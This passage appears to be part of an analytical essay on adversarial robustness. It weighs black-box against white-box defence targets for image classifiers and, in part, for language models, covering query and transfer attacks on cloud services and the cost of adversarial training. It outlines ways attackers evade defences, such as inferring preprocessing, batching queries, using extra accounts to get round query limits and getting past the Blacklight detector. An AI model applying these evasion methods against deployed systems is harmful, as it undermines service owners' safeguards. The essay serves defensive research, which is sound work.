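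To measure the effect, they built a cloud service called DeepAPI around three standard classifiers, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. They ran three attacks on local models and on the service, using 1,000 ImageNet images, at most 1,000 queries per image and a perturbation limit of ε = 0.05. Square Attack succeeded less often on the service and needed more queries. Bandits did much worse on the service, because many pixels of a large image have no effect on the shrunken version, so their measured slopes are zero. SimBA, which changes one random pixel at a time, did about equally well in both settings but succeeded on only about 5% of images.

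Time was another obstacle. One query to a cloud service typically takes half a second to two seconds, so 1,000 queries take 8 to 33 minutes. A smaller benchmark, with three attacks on three models and 100 images, took 120 hours, or about eight minutes per image for each combination of attack and model.

These results show that researchers should test attacks through the whole system, but they are weaker evidence that cloud services are safe. The attackers in the experiment did not try to find out how the service shrank its images. Attackers who do find out, which can take only a few dozen queries, regain most of their lost effectiveness. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström also cut the total time of their own attacks by a factor of about five by sending queries for several images at once. This works because cloud services spread requests over many machines, so 20 simultaneous queries to Google Cloud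 Vision took 1.1 seconds in total, compared with 0.4 seconds for one.

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström describe their work as the first study of online black-box attacks on cloud services, but there were several earlier ones. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues used a query attack to make Google Cloud Vision give a wrong answer of their choice. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020) reports a success rate above 90% against services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. That transfer attack used a substitute model and needed only two queries per image, so slow answers would hardly have hindered it. Wu and colleagues tested no transfer attacks.

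The trend also matters more than the effort an attack takes in any one year. In two years, the number of queries needed to attack an ImageNet network fell from hundreds of thousands per image with ZOO to a few hundred or fewer with Square Attack, although the two attacks measured the size of a change differently. Attackers have also had easier options. Malware authors, for example, can hide their code from antivirus programs with off-the-shelf packing tools, so they have had little reason to learn about gradients. Raff and colleagues concede that as companies block the easier options, attacking the model will eventually take the least effort, so they advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans. A research programme that takes ten years to produce usable defences has to start before attackers need to attack the model itself.

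### Cost

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues explain that ordinary models learn brittle patterns in the data, which help with prediction but are easy to exploit, and that a robust model has to do without them. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that researchers give the attacker unrealistic powers, and that any real robustness against such an attacker lowers accuracy more than a company can accept.

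Raff and colleagues give a formula for when robustness is worth the lost accuracy. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on others. If all mistakes are equally bad, the robust model is better when z is less than pA. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, it must lose less than 0.95 points, which means its accuracy must be above 94.05%.

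No current robust model is as accurate under attack as it is without one, and a successful attack often costs more than an ordinary mistake. A fraudulent loan that an honest customer would have repaid is one example. Both can go into the formula. Let R be the robust model's accuracy under attack, and let a successful attack cost k times as much as an ordinary mistake. The robust model prevents kpR in losses from attacks and adds (1 − p)z in ordinary mistakes, so it breaks even when

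p = z / (z + kR).

The table applies this to three cases. The first two compare the undefended and adversarially trained networks in Sitawarin and colleagues' tests, where R is accuracy under the strongest transfer attack. The third compares the undefended network from the first case with the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's collection, whose R was measured by white-box tests.

| Case | Accuracy lost (z) | Accuracy under attack (R) | Break-even share of attacks, k = 1 | Break-even share of attacks, k = 100 |
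|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, same architecture | 11.0 points | 68.8% | 13.8% | 0.16% |
| ImageNet, same architecture | 17.4 points | 36.2% | 32.5% | 0.48% |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 2.7 points | 75.3% | 3.5% | 0.04% |

If an attack does no more harm than any other mistake, few services receive enough attacks to justify adversarial training. One attack in several hundred inputs is enough to justify it if an attack does 100 times as much harm. The choice of k therefore affects the decision far more than the choice between the two CIFAR-10 models, and machine learning researchers cannot determine k themselves or measure it with their benchmarks.

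The figures also assume that every attack on the ordinary model works. Raff and colleagues cite a study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. Against such attackers, the CIFAR-10 network in the first row could gain only about 20 points from adversarial training. The break-even share for k = 1 would then rise from 14% to about 35%, which gives an individual company a good reason to wait.

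The share of attacks, p, is a weaker reason for researchers to change their target, because it depends on how well attacks work and because a very low value takes many checks to confirm. If someone publishes a tool that reliably gets past a popular filter, many more people will attack the filter, and last year's value of p will be badly out of date. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand to put an upper limit on p. If 300 checks find no attack, p is below 1% with 95% confidence, but showing that it is below 0.16% takes about 1,900 checks, and the result applies only to the period sampled.

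The accuracy loss has also shrunk, from 11 points in the first row to 2.7 in the last. The comparison favours adversarial training because the leaderboard doesn't limit model size, and a larger undefended network would probably have beaten 96.3%. Even so, the loss has shrunk because researchers kept working on white-box robustness after others had called the drop in accuracy unacceptable.

Training for white-box robustness also takes more computation. Raff and colleagues put the extra computation at 100 to over 1,000 times that of ordinary training. That seems too high for a given model and number of training steps, since ten-step PGD adds ten forward and backward passes to each ordinary one, which makes training take about 11 times as long. Robust models often need more data and more weights, which could account for some of the difference. A developer who releases a robust base model does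 the extra computation once for everyone who builds on it, although those who fine-tune the model then have to preserve its robustness.

### Measurement

Aiming for black-box robustness means guessing about the attacker. Researchers have to choose a query budget, what the target model returns and which substitute models the attacker uses, and each choice can change the result. One attack became ten times as successful against a robust model when Djilani and colleagues gave it better substitutes. The ranking of attacks can change too. When Suya and colleagues gave an older attack the same knowledge as a newer one that had supposedly beaten it, the older attack performed better. Some transfer attacks also did much better when every attack got the same running time instead of the same number of steps.

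A white-box target removes these choices because the attacker has full access to the model. Researchers still have to agree on the perturbation set, and the usual limits on pixel changes match few real threats. But anyone with the published model can check a claim about it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, a 2025 position paper on language models, argues that white-box tests are the most informative for this reason. It says these tests spread because researchers released the code and weights of their defences.

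In the same paper, Rando and colleagues warn that black-box tests of a company's private model can't separate robustness from obscurity. If an attack fails, the model may be robust, or the company may have added a filter that recognises that particular attack. They add that companies often update their models without saying so. A researcher who repeats a test a month later may get a different result and have no way of knowing whether the attack, the model or a filter is responsible.

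White-box tests can also mislead, because masked gradients can make a weak defence look robust. The problem is worse for language models, because the automated attacks are weak even without gradient masking. The position paper accepts that current tests overestimate robustness for this reason. A white-box test of a language model is therefore informative only if it includes the best black-box attacks and, ideally, people who write their own attacks.

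Critics also point out that the well-defined problems researchers study differ from real ones. A defence may resist pixel changes of 8 levels out of 255 but be no help against a deepfake. Rando and colleagues reply that this research has two good purposes, finding real vulnerabilities and understanding the problem scientifically, and that researchers should state which one each paper serves. For scientific work they prefer small, well-defined problems. Even robustness to small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade, and they see little hope for vaguer problems if researchers can't make progress on that one.

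The clearest advantage of targeting white-box robustness is measurement, but this mainly helps in comparing defences. A service owner who wants to know how exposed the service currently is will learn more from a realistic black-box test of the whole system, including its preprocessing, query limits and other safeguards.

### What the disagreement turns on

**How long the weights stay secret.** If a model's weights have a 10% chance of leaking each year, PubDef's expected accuracy under attack on ImageNet would fall below that of the robust Swin-L network after about six months, and below that of a robust ResNet-50 after about five and a half years. Few owners know their chance of a leak to within a factor of ten. If a product is built on a downloadable model, the base weights are already public.

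Where a single successful attack is enough to do serious harm, as with malware, white-box robustness makes sense as a long-term aim, but no current image or language model is robust enough to be the only safeguard. Attacks still fool the best robust CIFAR-10 model on about one in five of the images that it would otherwise classify correctly. If an attacker can choose from ten inputs, each with an independent one-in-five chance of being vulnerable, the chance that at least one works is 89%. Until models are more robust, their owners also need human review, second checks or limits on what the model can approve.

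**Whether owners can enforce query limits.** A limit per account does little if attackers can open more accounts. With a limit of 100 queries per account, two accounts would usually be enough for Square Attack to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Smalley quotes the House investigation as saying that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of proxies to collect many answers from American models. People who can hide that much traffic could easily hide a few hundred queries. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card for access, which makes extra accounts harder to open but doesn't cap their number. Opening new accounts helps less against a detector like Blacklight, which compares queries from all accounts, but attackers have found other ways to get past Blacklight.

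**Whether narrower defences last.** Hiding the scores lost much of its value when Brendel and colleagues published the Boundary Attack. PubDef could also lose much of its value if it became popular and attackers could practise on a published copy. Adversarial training has lasted better. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network in 2017, and the much stronger white-box attacks of 2020 lowered this only to 44%. However, this is only one method, and most other defences from that period that claimed white-box robustness failed within months.

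Frequent retraining might make narrow defences last longer, since an attack loses its value if the model changes before anyone can use it. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical* makes this argument for intrusion detectors that learn continually from new traffic. The argument is less convincing for an image classifier retrained on mostly the same photographs, because the old and new versions will probably share many adversarial examples.

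### Which deployments favour which target

| Deployment | What the attacker is likely to have | Better first target |
|---|---|---|
| Product built on a downloadable model | The base weights, or all of them | White-box |
| Software that runs on customers' devices | The model, or unlimited queries to it | White-box |
| Government or bank system with private weights | Time, money and perhaps stolen weights | White-box, with other safeguards |
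| Private hosted classifier whose mistakes are cheap | Some queries and public substitutes | Black-box |
| Login check that locks after a few failures | Public substitutes and a few attempts | Black-box, mainly transfer attacks |
| Intrusion detector inside a company | Neither weights nor answers | Blind changes |

Raff and colleagues think governments, banks and companies that supply models to other companies should worry most. Governments face other states with the resources to try many kinds of attack at once, and banks face constant attacks because the rewards are high. A supplier's model may end up in thousands of products, so one adversarial example might work in all of them.

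For a photo-tagging service, by contrast, an attack that makes it label a cat as a dog does almost no harm, while losing 11 points of ordinary accuracy would annoy every user. Its owner should prefer a defence that reduces accuracy only slightly, and could reasonably use no defence.

Login checks are a harder case. A lockout after a few failures makes query attacks impractical and leaves transfer attacks as the main threat. Sitawarin and colleagues designed PubDef for this situation. But one false match may give an attacker access to a bank account. The system's owner could train the model against attacks built on public substitute models and still ask for a second factor, such as a physical security key, which an altered photograph can't imitate.

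Researchers normally publish their methods and often their weights, so a defence that becomes popular will soon face attackers who can study it in full and practise on a copy. A company can combine a narrow defence with private weights and replace both the next year, but a method that many companies will rely on for a decade has to work after attackers have read the paper and downloaded the model. This is a reason for general-purpose research to aim first at white-box robustness.
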